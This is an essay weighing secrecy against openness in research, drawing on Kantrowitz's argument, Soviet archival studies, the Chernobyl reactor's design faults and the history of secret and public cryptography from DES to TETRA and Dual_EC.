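Arthur Kantrowitz turned Bohr's remark into a general argument in his essay *The Weapon of Openness*. According to Reason's *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, he had helped work out how to keep missile warheads from burning up as they re-entered the atmosphere, and his laboratory's powerful lasers later contributed to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles.

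Kantrowitz (1989) defined openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions. He accepted that openness also helps adversaries, and called it a weapon only if it helps one's own society more. He was writing about military technology during a long peacetime rivalry, and did not object to hiding the positions of submarines. He admitted that researchers like himself were biased because they are rewarded for publishing, but said that people inside secret organisations are biased too, because their power often comes from access to secrets.

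His core argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who described science as a process of trial and the elimination of error. Trial means taking unexpected ideas seriously. Any hierarchy is reluctant to do this, so someone with a new idea usually has to win support outside the organisation first, and in a secret project there is hardly anyone outside to persuade.

Kantrowitz distinguished between ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, and "cherished" errors, which powerful people protect for reasons of prestige, politics or money. Secret projects may correct ordinary errors well enough, but someone has to fight to remove a cherished one. In open science that fight takes place in journals and at meetings, where evidence counts for a good deal, while in a secret project it becomes a contest of political strength conducted in scientific jargon.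 He expected the difference between open and secret work to matter most for large advances, which depend on invention, and less for small improvements that engineers can plan.

In the summer of 1942, the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance resisted evidence that its torpedoes ran too deep. The depth gear was not especially secret. Powerful people can defend an embarrassing mistake without classification, so secrecy can only partly explain why such mistakes persist.

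Kantrowitz also claimed that secrecy corrupts organisations over time. Reagan's 1982 order on classification forbade officials to classify information to hide crimes, inefficiency or mistakes, to avoid embarrassment or to restrain competition. Kantrowitz read this list as a guide to what secrecy is useful for. He argued that when an official sees a colleague abuse secrecy successfully and go unpunished, the official does the same. As the abuse becomes normal, the rule becomes harder to enforce and the abuse spreads faster.

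This takes time, and Kantrowitz argued that secrecy can therefore succeed in an emergency. The United States created new scientific organisations at the start of the Second World War, and their staff brought the habits of open science with them and would not tolerate people who used secrecy to get ahead. He was convinced that the war would have gone quite differently if the country had entered it with an old, well-developed secrecy system.

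The wartime record fits this fairly well. The Radiation Laboratory and the atomic bomb project were new, while the torpedo station at Newport was old. But the new organisations also had far more money and many of the world's best physicists, so their age may not explain their success.

Kantrowitz's remedy was more modest than abolishing secrecy. He wanted the government to fund unclassified academic research on the science behind secret programmes, done by people with no access to the secrets. He called this research "uncoupled", because researchers who know no secrets can't give any away, even by their choice of topics. For SDI, one question was whether an enemy could fool the defence with decoys that looked like warheads. Kantrowitz would have kept decoy designs secret but let university researchers openly study how to tell a decoy from a warhead. If they found a countermeasure that no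 defence could beat, the country would save a great deal of money, and if they didn't, the public would have more reason to trust the programme. He cited open research on codes, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had objected to, as a working example.

He had already tried something similar in May 1985, when he arranged a public session at Dartmouth College where four scientists, including a leading critic of SDI, debated the program's technical basis. Reason reports that they agreed on far more than anyone expected and reduced their disputes to specific questions. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that open debate can find faults in a weapon, and SDI's actual designs stayed secret.

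### Objections to Kantrowitz

The essay contains very little evidence. Its broadest historical claim is that technology developed fastest in the most open countries, first in western Europe and then in America. But wealth and security also make it easier for a country to be open, so the causation may run partly the other way. Kantrowitz told Reason that he wanted to study the history of secrecy to make a better case.

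Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, accepts that secrecy does the harm Kantrowitz describes but doubts that the harm keeps growing. If it did, every secret organisation would eventually become a burden, but a country can accept a roughly constant level of harm for as long as the secrets are worth it. Lewis points to the NSA and to defence contractors, which have worked in secret for decades and did not seem dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. He grants that larger budgets could have hidden a decline, but thinks that anyone who claims there was one should have to show it.

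Lockheed's secret aircraft workshop in California, known as the Skunk Works, supports his view. It began in 1943, built the U-2 spy plane in the 1950s and was designing the first stealth aircraft more than thirty years after it started. Its record also makes the 1970 prediction of mediocre weapons research look wrong.

An example on the other side is the A-12, a stealth bomber that the US Navy developed under very strict secrecy in the 1980s. In April 1990 the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, told Congress that the programme was going well. Within weeks the contractors admitted that the aircraft was late and far over budget, and Cheney cancelled it in January 1991, after the Navy had spent billions of dollars. Critics blamed the access rules for keeping away people who would normally have checked the costs, but unclassified weapons programmes also overrun. Settling the matter would require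 comparing secret and open programmes of similar difficulty over several decades, and most of the necessary records are secret.

Lewis also would not limit the options to secrecy and publication, but would release each piece of information in whatever way helps responsible users most and dangerous ones least. This often means publishing it for everyone, as when enemies already know it or can't use it. In other cases it means telling only a chosen few. The policy is sensible, but somebody has to choose, and Kantrowitz's complaint was that officials attached to their own errors would choose badly.

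Private companies are a further difficulty for Kantrowitz's argument, because most of them develop products in secret and many do it very well. He hinted at an answer when he worried about operations that faced neither public scrutiny nor "free marketplace control". A company's secrecy mostly ends when it sells the product, and customers who find it unreliable can go elsewhere. A secret government programme may have only one customer, who has already paid. But the market is a check only when customers can notice faults, and they often can't notice rare faults until they cause an accident.

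### What secrecy cost the Soviet state

The Soviet Union should be the best test of Kantrowitz's argument, since it was extremely secretive for most of its seventy years. The economic historian Mark Harrison has worked in its archives for decades, and his *Secrecy and State Capacity* (2017) brings together what they show about secrecy and the state's ability to get things done.

In *Secret Leviathan*, Harrison later described the relationship between secrecy and how capable a government is as a tradeoff. He argues that a little secrecy makes a government more capable by keeping out opportunists and troublemakers, but that beyond some point more secrecy makes the rulers safer and the state less effective. Soviet rulers went well past that point. The economist Anders Åslund (2023) accepts most of this but disputes that a little secrecy helps. He objects that the Nordic countries have been extremely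 transparent since the eighteenth century and have some of the most capable governments in the world.

Soviet offices had to track every secret document from its creation to its destruction. The tracking system was itself secret, so they had to track its receipts and inventories too. In a sample of 1,003 management files from the KGB, the security police, in Soviet Lithuania between 1954 and 1982, Harrison found that about a third dealt with this accounting. On a comparable basis, that was roughly ten times his estimate for the American government in 2010. Harrison warns that the files may not reflect how officers spent their time, and that a security service may be untypical; civilian ministries presumably had fewer secrets to track.

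A law of June 1947 is closer to an experiment because Stalin imposed it unexpectedly. It set severe punishments for officials who disclosed secrets by accident. The location of labour camps was a secret, so a camp commandant could no longer legally tell the railway where to deliver supplies or identify the camp to its bank. Frightened officials wrote to their superiors, who formed committees that debated solutions for years and adopted none. The camps kept running because people found ways around the law. In March 1948 the government issued instructions for handling secret documents but classified the instructions "top secret", so officials cleared only for "secret" papers were not allowed to read the rules they had to follow.

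Secrecy also affected who got responsible jobs, since most of these required KGB clearance. In December 1972 the KGB in the Lithuanian city of Panevėžys listed 79 people who held senior posts despite 128 items of compromising evidence against them. Only three items concerned their own recent conduct, and most of the rest concerned their families or things they had done decades earlier. Harrison thinks such vetting probably held back some talented people, but he has no measure of how many, and the list shows that compromising evidence didn't always end a career.

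Some of his evidence closely matches Kantrowitz's account of corruption. In the 1930s, Soviet weapons designers used secrecy to keep customers and competitors away from their projects. Arms factories refused to give the defence ministry their production costs, although the law tied prices to those costs. Press reports suggest that the same thing was happening fifty years later, which is evidence that the abuse lasted but not that it grew worse.

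By the 1980s Soviet leaders didn't know how much their country was spending on defence. The official figure for 1980 was 17.1 billion roubles, less than the population spent on sugar and sweets. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated 94 billion, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute 48.7 billion. In November 1986 the central committee of the Communist Party decided to disclose the real total, because Western distrust was holding up arms control talks. Officials then found they couldn't calculate it, because weapons prices concealed so many subsidies that the total was too small to be believable. One senior official proposed making up a more plausible figure. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, announced a figure of 77.3 billion, which Western experts also doubted.

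The Russian economist Dmitry Fomin thinks Harrison misunderstands the reasons for Soviet secrecy. In his review *Миф о Левиафане* ("The myth of Leviathan"), Fomin (2024) argues that the Soviet Union kept secrets because it faced military threats for longer than other countries did. He divides its history into three periods. Until 1931 the government published a great deal. From 1932, after Japan's invasion of Manchuria, until 1956, it hid as much as it could while military spending was very high. After 1957, with nuclear weapons and missiles to protect it, the government allowed more openness and resumed its statistical yearbook. Fomin adds that Britain and Germany also hid economic statistics during the Second World War.

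Much of the review is polemic, including several pages on Churchill's debts and the habits of the British upper class. But Fomin makes a fair point that Harrison does not measure the benefits of secrecy. Soviet secrecy misled the West about important weapons. In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, which was nearly four years too late. In a war, that error could have done the United States serious harm.

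Fomin's chronology is less convincing. Harrison reports that the Soviet government began lying about its military budget in 1930, to look peaceful at disarmament talks in Geneva, and went back to publishing honest figures in 1936, when the danger of war was growing. Almost all the Lithuanian files date from Fomin's third, more relaxed period, yet one in three still dealt with tracking secrets. An external threat might explain why secrecy started, but not why it continued to take so much work.

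Neither Harrison nor Kantrowitz shows what secrecy did to Soviet technology as a whole. Its effects are hard to separate from those of central planning, little competition and a habit of punishing bad news, and the Soviet Union built excellent rockets despite all of these. Harrison thinks secrecy was rational for the rulers, because the regime collapsed soon after they gave it up. In 1989 Kantrowitz took Gorbachev's policy of openness as a sign that even Soviet leaders now saw openness as a source of strength. The policy did not prevent the Soviet Union from collapsing two years later, though it may well have been good for the people who lived there.

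### The RBMK reactor

The Soviet nuclear industry provides a more direct test, because particular faults can be traced from discovery to disaster. The RBMK was a large uranium-fuelled power reactor that used graphite to slow neutrons and ordinary water to carry away heat. Fifteen were operating in 1986. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also made the country's nuclear weapons, controlled the institutes that had designed the reactor.

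Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does. When water in an RBMK boiled away, more neutrons were therefore free to split uranium, which produced more heat and so more steam. Engineers call this a positive void effect. Other effects normally kept it in check, but they could fail to do so in some conditions, especially at low power.

The second fault was in the rods that were supposed to stop the reactor. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how most rods had a neutron-absorbing section with a piece of graphite hanging below it. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below. As the rod came down again, the graphite first pushed the water out of the bottom of its channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so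 the chain reaction there briefly sped up. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

The first serious warning came at the Leningrad plant in November 1975. During a restart, part of the core of Unit 1 overheated, damaging fuel channels and releasing radioactive material. Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who later led a Soviet investigation, told Nuclear Engineering International that the void effect had first appeared there. He said the designers had known about it before they started the first RBMK and did practically nothing. The authorities kept the accident from the public, and staff at other plants learned little about it.

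In 1983, physicists starting up a new RBMK reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania measured a rise in power as the control rods went in. This time, according to later accounts, the designers told other plants and announced that they would limit how far operators could withdraw the rods. They never imposed the limit. The operating instructions at Chernobyl didn't warn that the emergency shutdown button could increase the reactor's power.

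On 26 April 1986 the staff of Chernobyl's Unit 4 were running a safety test at low power, with nearly all the control rods withdrawn. At the end of the test someone pressed the emergency shutdown button. As the rods started down, the reaction surged at the bottom of the core and turned water to steam, which strengthened the reaction further through the void effect. Steinberg says the power rose almost a thousandfold before the reactor broke apart.

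Foreigners could have read about one of the two faults, the void effect, for years. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, published that August, quoted a 1975 American textbook on the tendency of such reactors to speed up when they lose cooling water, which the textbook's author called "obviously not a desirable state of affairs". Secrecy about the effect therefore kept very little from the Soviet Union's rivals. It mostly kept Soviet operators and the Soviet public uninformed.

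But secrecy was only one cause, and Steinberg himself puts money first. The government wanted nuclear power quickly so that it could export more oil and gas. Soviet factories could easily make parts for the RBMK, but not enough of the heavy steel vessels that a safer type of reactor needed. Steinberg blames the designers' arrogance on their complete freedom from outside oversight, criticism and competition, but better-informed critics might still have lost the argument because of cost.

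The United States, an open country, had made a similar mistake. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misunderstood the problem. Engineers at the reactor's designer wrote memos urging the company to warn other plants. No clear warning reached Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania before the same kind of valve stuck there in March 1979 and part of the core melted. The memos had got lost in a large company, and nobody had classified them.

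The two countries differed more in what they did afterwards. An American presidential commission published its findings on Three Mile Island within seven months, and the industry changed its training and the way it shared reports of near-accidents. In the foreword to the 1992 report, the head of the IAEA observed that the Soviet Union had not acted on those lessons before Chernobyl. The lessons were publicly available, so the Soviet nuclear industry could have benefited from American openness but failed to do so.

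### How the official account changed

The Soviet government explained the Chernobyl accident to foreign experts in Vienna in August 1986. Its delegation, led by the chemist Valery Legasov, admitted some weaknesses in the reactor's design but put most of the blame on the operators. The Soviet report, as quoted in Time, listed "loss of a sense of danger" among their failings. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible and based their first report on it. They could not check whether the operators had broken the rules, or whether the rules had made sense.

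Officials in Moscow already knew that the reactor's design had contributed to the accident. According to Steinberg, the Kurchatov Institute, which had supervised the reactor's science, reviewed 13 possible causes in May and June 1986 and confirmed only one, the descending rods combined with the void effect. In June the party leadership privately blamed serious errors by the designers. The same institute then prepared the report for Vienna. Steinberg suspects that the ministry persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation, but admits this is a guess.

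Engineers began modifying the remaining RBMKs in May and June 1986, years before the government publicly accepted what had gone wrong. A secretive organisation can evidently fix a fault when its leaders are frightened enough, but this one had not acted on the smaller warnings of 1975 and 1983. Public criticism then might have created some of the pressure that the explosion created later.

In 1989 Steinberg, by then at the Soviet nuclear regulator, told its chairman that the Vienna account was wrong and got permission to investigate. The design institutes refused to give him data from the reactor. He found copies among the evidence from the operators' criminal trial, which was kept in a separate room at the Supreme Court because the papers were radioactive. Several specialists from the ministry that had built the reactor helped him, and much of his report rested on their calculations. The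 specialists had had no way to make their results public, much as Kantrowitz would have predicted.

The IAEA's advisers published his commission's findings in November 1992 along with their own revised report, INSAG-7. They now gave much more weight to the design of the reactor and its rods, and to poor communication between designers, operators and regulators. Some of the rules the operators had supposedly broken turned out not to have existed before the accident. But the advisers did not clear the operators and, according to the IAEA's summary, stood by their general conclusions of 1986. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the test, had been sentenced to ten years in prison. He thought even the new report got important details wrong, and wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that he had pointed out one of them to the agency in 1987.

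The false account protected the designers' reputation for a few years at most. Steinberg believes it damaged trust in Soviet specialists for much longer. Public opposition after the accident also stopped construction of many planned Soviet reactors, though an honest explanation in 1986 would probably not have prevented that.

### Radar reflection and the stealth aircraft

Openness could also hurt the Soviet Union. In 1962 Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at a radio engineering institute in Moscow, published a book on how objects scatter radio waves. Engineers could already estimate the reflection from a large smooth surface well, but their method neglected the edges, where electric currents behave differently and scatter waves in many directions. Ufimtsev worked out a correction for the edges.

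This turned out to be what the designers of stealth aircraft needed. Flat panels set at suitable angles reflect most of a radar beam away from the radar that sent it. Much of what still returns comes from the edges, so designers need to calculate that part to tell a good shape from a bad one.

The US Air Force translated the book in 1971. In the mid-1970s Denys Overholser, an engineer at the Skunk Works, read the translation and used its theory in a computer program that predicted how visible a shape would be to radar. Ben Rich, who ran the Skunk Works, later called the book the breakthrough that made stealth possible. A small test aircraft flew in 1977, and its successor, the F-117 attack aircraft, entered service in 1983. In 1991 F-117s bombed Baghdad without loss, against air defences that relied heavily on Soviet equipment.

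Publication usually helps researchers at home more than rivals, but publishing Ufimtsev's work did not. Soviet aircraft designers reportedly took no interest in it, and they had less computing power to exploit it. The Pentagon did not officially acknowledge the F-117 until November 1988, which gave other countries less time to prepare for it. The United States thus combined a rival's open theory with its own secret engineering. The Defense Science Board had recommended a similar approach in 1970, with research kept open and production details closed.

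Censoring Ufimtsev's book might have delayed the Americans, but probably not for long. The American mathematician Joseph Keller published a different theory of how waves scatter from edges at about the same time, and engineers could have started from that. A Soviet censor in 1962 would also have had little reason to single out the book, since the computers that made it useful for designing aircraft didn't yet exist. To be sure of stopping it, he would have had to suppress a lot of ordinary radio physics, which Soviet radar engineers also needed.

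## Secret and public cryptography, 1970 to 2023

Cryptography comes close to a controlled comparison between secret and open research. Until about 1970, governments did nearly all the serious work on ciphers, and did it in secret. Researchers in universities and companies then began working on the same mathematical problems and published their answers, so it is possible to compare what each group found and when.

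Government cryptographers could read everything the public researchers published and gave almost nothing back. Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, thought this was normal for the subject. He wrote in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that most scientists want to publish first, but a cryptographer's work is most valuable when possible adversaries know least about it.

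### Differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between cash machines and a central computer. The resulting cipher became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. It scrambles a message in sixteen rounds, using a key of 56 bits (zeros and ones). In each round, eight tables called S-boxes replace groups of six bits with groups of four. The government published the whole cipher, but IBM and the NSA, which had advised on it, would not explain how IBM had chosen the tables, and many people suspected a hidden weakness.

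Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, finally explained the silence. He had helped design the tables, known as S-boxes, and the team had known since 1974 about a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the target machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The cipher combines both messages in a pair with the same key bits, which cancel out when the attacker compares the two, so he can follow the difference through the cipher without knowing the key. An S-box turns a given input difference into some output differences more often than others. The attacker looks for pairs that follow the most likely path through all the rounds, because those pairs reveal parts of the key.

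IBM chose tables in which, for any input difference, at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs produce the same output difference. Each table on the path therefore cuts the attacker's chances to a quarter or less, and further rules forced the path through at least 1.6 tables per round on average. Over the twelve rounds that matter most, the path passes through about 19 tables, and the attacker's odds are worse than one in 200 billion. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later estimated that the attack on DES would need about 160 trillion chosen messages, which made it impractical.

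According to Coppersmith, IBM kept its design rules secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed the attack and weakened an American advantage over other countries. The attack stayed secret until 1990, when Sean Murphy published a paper using it against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Biham and Shamir soon published attacks on several other ciphers.

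FEAL suggests how useful the secret was. Its designers evidently didn't know about the attack, and a foreign government that made the same mistake would have exposed its messages to the NSA. But American designers who didn't know about the attack were no better off. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir say that Snefru, a design by the American cryptographer Ralph Merkle, prompted them to extend the attack to another class of algorithms.

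Public critics missed differential cryptanalysis for years, but they found the real weakness of DES, its short key, without inside knowledge. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, warned that a rich government could build a machine to try every 56-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built one for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours.

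### Crypto AG

The Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin sold cipher machines to much of the world. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* recounts that when he visited Washington in 1950, American officials thought his new equipment was too strong for them to break but too weak for them to use. He reached an unwritten understanding with them, and in June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought his Swiss company, Crypto AG.

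*The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) draws on internal histories from the CIA and Germany's BND to describe how the two agencies rigged the algorithms in Crypto AG's encryption machines so that they could easily read customers' messages. More than 120 countries bought the machines, including Iran, India and Pakistan. At times, including in the 1980s, Crypto AG accounted for about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. During the Falklands War, the Americans passed Britain intelligence about Argentina's forces. Crypto AG also made a profit, which the two agencies shared.

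The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, because they suspected the company's links to the West. American analysts still learned a good deal about both from other countries' dealings with them. But the trick worked best on governments that, unlike the main rivals, couldn't examine a cipher machine properly.

In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman who did not know that his products were rigged. The Germans came to believe that exposure was too likely and sold their share to the CIA, which continued the operation until 2018. By then strong encryption was easy to get elsewhere.

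The operation was an enormous intelligence success, but it is weaker evidence that a country should keep outsiders from testing its own technology, because the agencies were hiding faults in equipment that other countries relied on. American forces did not depend on the rigged machines, so the United States lost little by leaving the faults in place.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

In the 1960s the British armed forces had to distribute huge quantities of secret keys, because sender and receiver both needed the same key, and everyone assumed there was no alternative. Then Ellis came across a wartime report from the American telephone company Bell, which proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line and then subtract it. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, and the caller needed no key. Ellis realised that secure messages might be possible without a shared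 secret if the recipient took part in the encryption. In January 1970 he wrote an internal report proving that this could work in principle.

His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt it. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard if they are large enough. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, later devised a way for two people to agree on a secret number over an open line.

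Diffie and Hellman published the same general idea in 1976, along with a method almost identical to Williamson's. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described RSA, which includes Cocks's method as a special case. GCHQ's lead had lasted less than three and a half years, but it said nothing in public until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (Singh, 1999) tells the British story. The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson questioned that story. Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery independently, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

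It is hard to find anything Britain gained from its silence. Ellis deliberately did not describe specific applications, so some may have existed. But in December 1977, almost eight years after his proof, he wrote in another internal paper that people were now considering possible uses, and that many of them feared an enemy could pose as the recipient.

The public researchers had already proposed digital signatures, which let a sender prove that a message is theirs and help with that problem. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, notes that signatures never occurred to the British. He also thinks the British did not see their invention as a solution to distributing keys. That is harder to reconcile with Ellis's account, though Ellis was writing years afterwards.

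MIT patented RSA, and the algorithm's inventors founded a company that sold in 1996 for more than $200 million. Britain might not have earned much by publishing GCHQ's work in 1973, when computers were slow and few businesses wanted encryption, but many more people would have looked for uses and flaws. Diffie later recalled Ellis telling him that the Americans had done much more with the idea than GCHQ had.

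### Inman's case against open research

The NSA did not welcome the new public research. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a cipher invention by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, under the 1951 law that had made the wartime patent orders permanent. It withdrew the order within weeks, after protests. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, then sought a compromise, and in 1981 a committee of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily show the agency their papers before publication.

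According to Kantrowitz, Inman objected that open research would show other countries that their codes were insecure and might produce codes that even the NSA couldn't break. Inman thought some tension was inevitable between scientists who wanted to publish and a government that had to protect information.

Kantrowitz replied that this undermined the case for secrecy. The NSA was assuming that other countries' best secret agencies would miss techniques that a handful of mathematicians working in public could find. If those agencies could miss them, the NSA might be missing some too, and open research would give it early warning. He added that secret organisations had often put disastrous faith in their own codes. For example, the German navy repeatedly concluded during the war that its Enigma machine was secure.

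Inman was largely right about what would happen. Public research exposed weak ciphers such as FEAL and spread strong encryption around the world, which helped make Crypto AG obsolete. Kantrowitz's suspicion that the NSA was missing things has less support. The agency knew about differential cryptanalysis about sixteen years before the public did, and GCHQ was ahead on public-key methods. Still, in 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published a different attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needed fewer messages to break DES. DES was not nearly as resistant to this attack, which suggests that its designers hadn't known about it.

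In his objections, Inman also gave little weight to American banks and companies, which needed good ciphers too. The NSA could design a cipher for them, but people would have to trust it.

### Clipper and the mobile-phone ciphers

In 1993 the American government offered the Clipper chip for secure telephones. It used Skipjack, a classified cipher designed by the NSA. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key in two halves, so that police with legal authority could decrypt calls. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) gives the NSA's term for this arrangement, "NOBUS", short for "nobody but us". The encryption is supposed to be strong against everyone except the people with the special key.

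In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype of the NSA's encryption chip. Each encrypted conversation began with a block of data that police would need to recover the key, and the receiving chip would not work unless a 16-bit checksum in the block was correct. Because the checksum had only 65,536 possible values, Blaze could try random blocks until the chip accepted one, which took about forty minutes on average. Two users could then communicate using the NSA's strong cipher without the police being able to recover the key from the block. The agency replied that anyone wanting to avoid the police had easier ways to do it.

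This was an embarrassing mistake by the world's largest employer of cryptographers, and an outsider found it soon after getting hold of the hardware. But Skipjack itself was a good cipher, even though the NSA had designed it in secret. After the NSA declassified it in 1998, public researchers soon broke versions with up to 31 of its 32 rounds, but not the full cipher. Still, few people had wanted to buy a cipher that they couldn't inspect and whose keys the government held.

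European mobile phones used secret ciphers too. In 1999 researchers extracted two of them, A5/1 and A5/2, from a handset. Others broke A5/2, the weaker export version, within days, and a practical attack on A5/1 followed. In 2021 a mostly European team showed that GEA-1, which protected early mobile internet connections, had a 64-bit key but gave only 40 bits of protection. The team calculated that this was extremely unlikely to be an accident.

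### The TETRA radio cipher

Police forces, armies, railways and power companies around the world use a European radio standard called TETRA. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published most of the standard but showed the ciphers only to approved manufacturers that signed nondisclosure agreements. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) describe in *All cops are broadcasting* how they extracted the ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio.

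One of them, TEA1, is for general use worldwide. It takes an 80-bit key but first compresses it to 32 bits. Each bit removed halves the number of keys to try, so losing 48 bits makes the search about 280 trillion times shorter. The researchers tried all 4.3 billion remaining keys in 52 seconds on one graphics card. At the same speed, a full 80-bit search would take about 460 million years.

Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, defended the design in the journalist Kim Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He said that a cipher with a full 80 bits of protection would not have qualified for export, and that 32 bits was probably enough 25 years earlier. The researchers responded by breaking TEA1 on a 1998 laptop, according to Crypto Museum. Murgatroyd also said that the group developing the TETRA standard had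 not known about the shorter key until the designers delivered the cipher.

Others already knew that the encryption was weak. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) cites a leaked 2006 American diplomatic cable about Italian TETRA radios for Iran, which described their encryption as less than 40 bits. Meijer and colleagues learned that a team at Ruhr University Bochum had received the cipher from an anonymous source and found the same weakness, but did not intend to publish it. Meijer and colleagues think hostile governments probably had the specification too. But an electricity company that bought TEA1 radios had no reason to doubt the advertised 80 bits.

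Some of the other faults were accidental. An attacker with a false base station could reset a radio's clock so that it encrypted new messages with the same stream of bits as old ones, and then work out their contents. This flaw affected every TETRA cipher. Murgatroyd thanked the researchers for finding three vulnerabilities that his group "weren't really aware of", but pointed out that, except for TEA1, the faults were in the published protocol, not the secret algorithms.

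That is partly fair. Anyone could have found the clock attack, and Meijer and colleagues can only speculate that the secrecy around the ciphers discouraged researchers from looking. But the scheme that hides radios' identities was also secret, and they broke it in 16 seconds.

The researchers told ETSI about the problems early in 2022 and waited until the summer of 2023 to publish. Manufacturers used the time to prepare updates, but nobody can repair TEA1 without making it incompatible with existing radios. ETSI designed replacement ciphers and at first also kept those secret, on the advice of governments. When Zetter asked why ETSI didn't publish them, Murgatroyd said he didn't know. In October his committee agreed to publish all of TETRA's radio ciphers, and ETSI (2023) invited academics to review them.

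Murgatroyd had also recommended a second layer of encryption for users who needed high security. Schneier (2025), in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*, reports that the same Dutch researchers examined one such product and found that it reduced a 128-bit key to 56 bits.

### Dual_EC and the Juniper break-in

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so computers make them with random number generators. In 2006 the American standards institute NIST approved one called Dual_EC, which the NSA had designed. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. The generator holds a secret number *s* and derives its output from *s* times Q and its next secret number from *s* times P.

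Whoever chose the points may know a number *d* such that P equals *d* times Q. Anyone who knows *d* can multiply an observed output by it to get the generator's next secret number, and can predict everything the generator produces from then on. No publicly known method makes this feasible without *d*. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the problem at a conference in 2007. In 2013 the New York Times reported on documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden that strongly implied the agency had deliberately built in the weakness, and NIST withdrew its recommendation.

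The American company Juniper Networks added Dual_EC to its network security devices in 2008, a year after the public warning. Bloomberg's *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021) cites former employees who said that the Pentagon had tied some contracts to the use of the algorithm and that some engineers were uneasy about it. CyberScoop reported that Juniper told congressional investigators only that a customer had asked for it.

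Juniper believed it was protected because it used its own value for Q and fed the output through a second generator. Checkoway and colleagues found that a programming error kept the second generator from ever running, and that the accredited laboratory that certified the product had missed the error. Each connection revealed enough output to leave an attacker only 65,536 possibilities to check.

In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with their own. Bloomberg attributes the change to a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. Juniper unknowingly shipped the altered software for three years, and its customers included US federal agencies. The change was almost impossible to detect by testing the devices, because the output looked as random as before. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed the danger by putting their own Q into a Juniper device and decrypting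 its traffic.

Nobody outside Juniper knows how it generated its original Q, or whether anyone ever had the matching *d*. But the "nobody but us" assumption had clearly failed, because Dual_EC let the intruders substitute their own key by changing a few constants instead of stealing one.

The case is also a problem for supporters of openness, because the weakness had been public since 2007. Buyers trusted the official standard more than two researchers at a conference, and the researchers' talk may have shown the intruders what to change. Publication helped only once someone with the power to remove the generator paid attention. Juniper at first just restored its old Q, and it promised to remove Dual_EC only after the press covered the academics' work. The NSA's own conclusions are unavailable. *Spy agency ducks questions about 'back doors' in tech products* (Menn, 2020) quotes a spokesman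 for Senator Ron Wyden, who said the agency had told the senator's staff about a "lessons learned" report on Juniper and later said it could not find the report.

### The contest for a new standard

NIST had used a very different procedure to replace DES. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Entrants had to publish their designs and reasoning, and anyone could attack them. NIST accepted fifteen ciphers as candidates. Rival cryptographers found serious flaws in Deutsche Telekom's cipher, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

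Daemen and Rijmen designed their cipher to resist differential and linear cryptanalysis, and could show why it did. If both attacks had still been secret in 1997, neither they nor their critics could have done this.

In June 2003 the American government approved AES for secret information, and versions with longer keys for top secret information. The NSA had examined the finalists and considered them all strong enough, so it wasn't relying only on outsiders. By then the government also bought much of its equipment from commercial companies and needed to communicate securely with allies. A secret cipher would have required special hardware that the government had to guard and could not freely share. Such hardware is unnecessary if only the key has to stay secret, as Kerckhoffs had proposed.

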